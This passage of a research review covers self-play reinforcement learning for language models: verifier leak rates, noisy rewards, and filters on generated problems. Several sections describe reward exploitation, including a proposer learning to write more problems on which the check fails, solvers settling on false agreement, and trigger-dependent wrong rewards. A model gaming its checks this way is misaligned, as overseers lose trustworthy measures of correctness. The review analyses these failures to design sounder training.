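At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out output-prediction problems hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The warning sign in the training data therefore appeared at a much lower leak rate than the collapse in held-out accuracy.

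A broader benchmark that mixed in easier problems and other tasks hid the collapse. At a leak rate of 40%, the model scored 0.329 on this benchmark, slightly above its score of 0.313 before training. The score fell below that starting value only at a leak rate of 70%. A comparison with the strictly gated run, which reached 0.619, would have exposed the problem.

The leak rate is the share of invalid programs that the gate admits, which can differ greatly from the share of admitted programs that are invalid. If half of the proposals are invalid, a 40% leak admits 20 invalid programs for every 50 valid ones, so 29% of the admitted programs are invalid. If 90% of the proposals are invalid, the same leak admits 36 invalid programs for every 10 valid ones, or 78%. A proposer that learns to write more invalid programs can therefore make a tolerable leak harmful without any change to the gate. Feng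 and colleagues' condition has the same weakness in self-play. A verifier with a 40% leak has a p* of 0.71, and a proposer can cross that limit during training, whereas a fixed generator stays on one side of it.

In another test, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then opened a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the beginning, and their explanation gives no reason why a later leak should do more damage. They apparently ran each setting only once, so the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, and the thresholds of 5% and 40% are rough.

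### Noisy checks on fixed problems

Reinforcement learning often tolerates much larger errors when the problems stay the same. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this with a quantity called Youden's index,

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the checker rewards and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. A correct answer earns J more than a wrong one on average. If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.4, and training still favours correct answers, only more slowly. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and performance changed from improvement to decline at J = 0, as predicted. The theory assumes that the model sometimes finds a correct answer, since otherwise there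 is nothing to reinforce.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how incorrect test results affect performance over a limited training run. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, there was a set probability that they would invert the test results for all its answers. Average performance stayed within one point of training with correct results at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points.

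An error rate of 20% in both directions gives J = 0.6, as does a gate with a 40% leak. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, that leak reduced accuracy to almost zero. They infer that self-play is much less tolerant of errors, because bad problems change the proposer, which then writes more of them.

This is plausible, but J describes the reward for an answer in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, whereas in the leak experiment it describes which problems enter the pool. The solver's reward in the leak experiment was also computed without the correct answers at every leak rate. The comparison therefore combines two changes, a proposer that adapts and a reward that ignores correctness. Repeating the leak experiment with a grounded solver, or training a solver on the same share of invalid programs from a proposer that does not learn, would separate their effects.

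The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. The random errors in Plesner and colleagues' experiments tend to cancel out because the same problem may get the correct reward the next time it appears. When they used a language model as the checker, its mistakes depended on the content of the answers. The peak score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested wrong rewards that depended on a trigger, such as the word "python". Training collapsed when the trigger always caused a wrong reward, was slow but did not fully collapse when it did so 80% of the time, and was nearly normal at 50%.

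Persistent errors are not always harmful, however. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems with about three tests each and another on problems with about a hundred. The small test sets often accepted wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, across five seeds, the models differed by 0.20 points on held-out problems. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, so the model trained on the small test sets was not learning to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, likewise finds that exploitable errors lead to stagnation or collapse, whereas random errors mostly delay learning.

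Errors in the check are easier to exploit in self-play because the proposer chooses the problems. A solver working on fixed problems can benefit from a weak test only where one exists, while a proposer can write more problems of the kind on which the check fails, as it did with the ambiguous Python programs.

### Whether a grounded proposer speeds up collapse

Surprisingly, Pu and colleagues found that in the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the grounded proposer led to false agreement in fewer steps than the ungrounded one. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a grounded proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to agree, and that without a grounded reward the solver can settle on a wrong answer just as well as on a right one.

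The evidence for this is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero, at 0.002 with the grounded proposer and 0.007 with the ungrounded one, so the claim rests on the speed of collapse in a single pair of runs. On the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended much higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18, which is the opposite of what one would expect if clean problems generally made false agreement easier. The small language produces only whole numbers, which could change how agreement develops, but the result at least limits the claim to Python. With the gate on, Python accuracy was the same with either proposer. The experiment therefore gives little reason to avoid a grounded proposer, but it does show that grounding the proposer cannot replace a gate.

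### When admissible problems become rare

The strict gate kept training stable, but new problems became scarce. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool. In the run with grounded rewards for both roles, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps while new problems arrived. It then improved more slowly by repeating stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

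Loosening the gate did not help, since the share of admitted proposals stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that most proposals failed because their difficulty did not suit the solver. But they define the gate as checking only whether a program runs, so some other rule must have rejected proposals for their difficulty, and they do not report how many failed for each reason. They recommend occasionally adding outside problems instead of loosening the gate.

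The number of rejected problems can fall during training, as it did in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026). That system's filter checks for unreadable output, programs that take too long and inadequate test cases, and the proposer receives a fixed penalty for each failure. A proposer can learn to avoid these faults, but keeping problems suitably difficult is harder because the right difficulty changes as the solver improves.

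*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) kept generating new training problems for three rounds. Qwen3-4B wrote Lua programs and predicted each program's output four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction joined the training pool, labeled with the interpreter's output. Each round trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. Accuracy on a new exam of 2,340 programs, averaged over four repetitions, rose from 8.3% before training to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after the three rounds. The share of proposed programs that the model got wrong at least once fell from 84–93% to 47–54%, which still left plenty of new problems.

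The training method probably helps explain the difference. Schröder used supervised updates on the interpreter's answers, so the model could learn even from hard programs whose output it never predicted correctly. A policy-gradient update on such a program has no effect, because every answer earns zero reward. Schröder's experiment was also short, and the proposer had no reward of its own to exploit.

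It is less clear that the model needed to learn between rounds of writing problems. A copy trained once, on 2,100 programs all written by the untrained model, reached 14.6%. The round-by-round method scored 2.1 points higher, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from having more checked problems.

### Valid problems that teach little

*CompassPlay* (2026) points out that checking answers does not measure how useful a problem is for training. Usefulness could be measured by training a copy of the solver on each group of problems and testing it, but that takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* instead compares the gradient from the generated problem with the gradient from a set of reference problems. If their cosine similarity is high, training on the generated problem should move the solver in a direction that also helps with the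 reference problems, and the proposer gets a higher reward. For programming, the reference set consists of outside problems with known solutions, so this measure depends on outside data even though Python alone can check the generated problems.

Which valid problems the solver trains on can matter a great deal. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) checks every generated problem, keeps those that the solver gets right in one to seven of eight attempts, and samples hard problems more often than easy ones. Average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.1% when the proposer was not trained, and to 72.9% when the system had no store of earlier problems to reuse. Problems were still verified in both tests, so these losses reflect which valid problems the solver practised on.

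*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* also tries to judge usefulness, using an additional Guide role. A gate can remove invalid problems before a usefulness score ranks the rest. Neither guarantees variety, since a thousand list-sorting programs could all be valid and suitably difficult.

### Gates for subjects without an executor

No program can settle whether most questions in mathematics, history or law are well posed. R-Zero relies instead on agreement among the solver's answers, which can work against its purpose. Based on the validity figures that Li, Huang and colleagues report for the fifth round, its filter was about 1.7 times as likely to admit an invalid question as a valid one. Applying Feng and colleagues' formula to questions instead of labels gives a p* of about 0.37, which is worse than the 0.5 for no filter. The estimate is approximate because it comes from a sample of 200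 questions, but it shows that a filter can do harm if it selects for the wrong property.

R-Quest trains the solver to recognise flawed questions. The solver responds to each question nine times and may reply that the question is invalid. If it does so in more than half of its responses, the system rejects the question and gives the proposer a negative reward. The solver could catch every flawed question by rejecting all questions, so its initial training includes a penalty for rejecting valid ones. In each later round, a tenth of its training data comes from those initial examples, which helps it keep the skill.

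Qwen3-4B-Base gained 5.5 points in mathematics with R-Quest, and the initial training accounts for only 0.9 of them, so the benefit came mainly from better questions during self-play. But the solver learned to judge R-Zero's questions from a much stronger model's labels, and it would still accept a question with a flaw it does not understand. Two groups of solver answers can also share the same misreading of a question, just as they can share a wrong majority answer.

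Search Self-play checks whether the solver can answer a question using the proposer's documents. Lu, Wen and colleagues compared versions of this check.

| Check on each question | Simpler benchmarks | Multi-step benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

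The check raised accuracy considerably, although it cannot prove that a question has only one answer. Making the check harder by adding unrelated documents helped up to a point, but with seven of them, accuracy on multi-step questions was slightly lower than with no check. The researchers attribute this to confusion during verification. A confused solver will reject some valid questions, probably the more complicated ones, which it most needs to train on.
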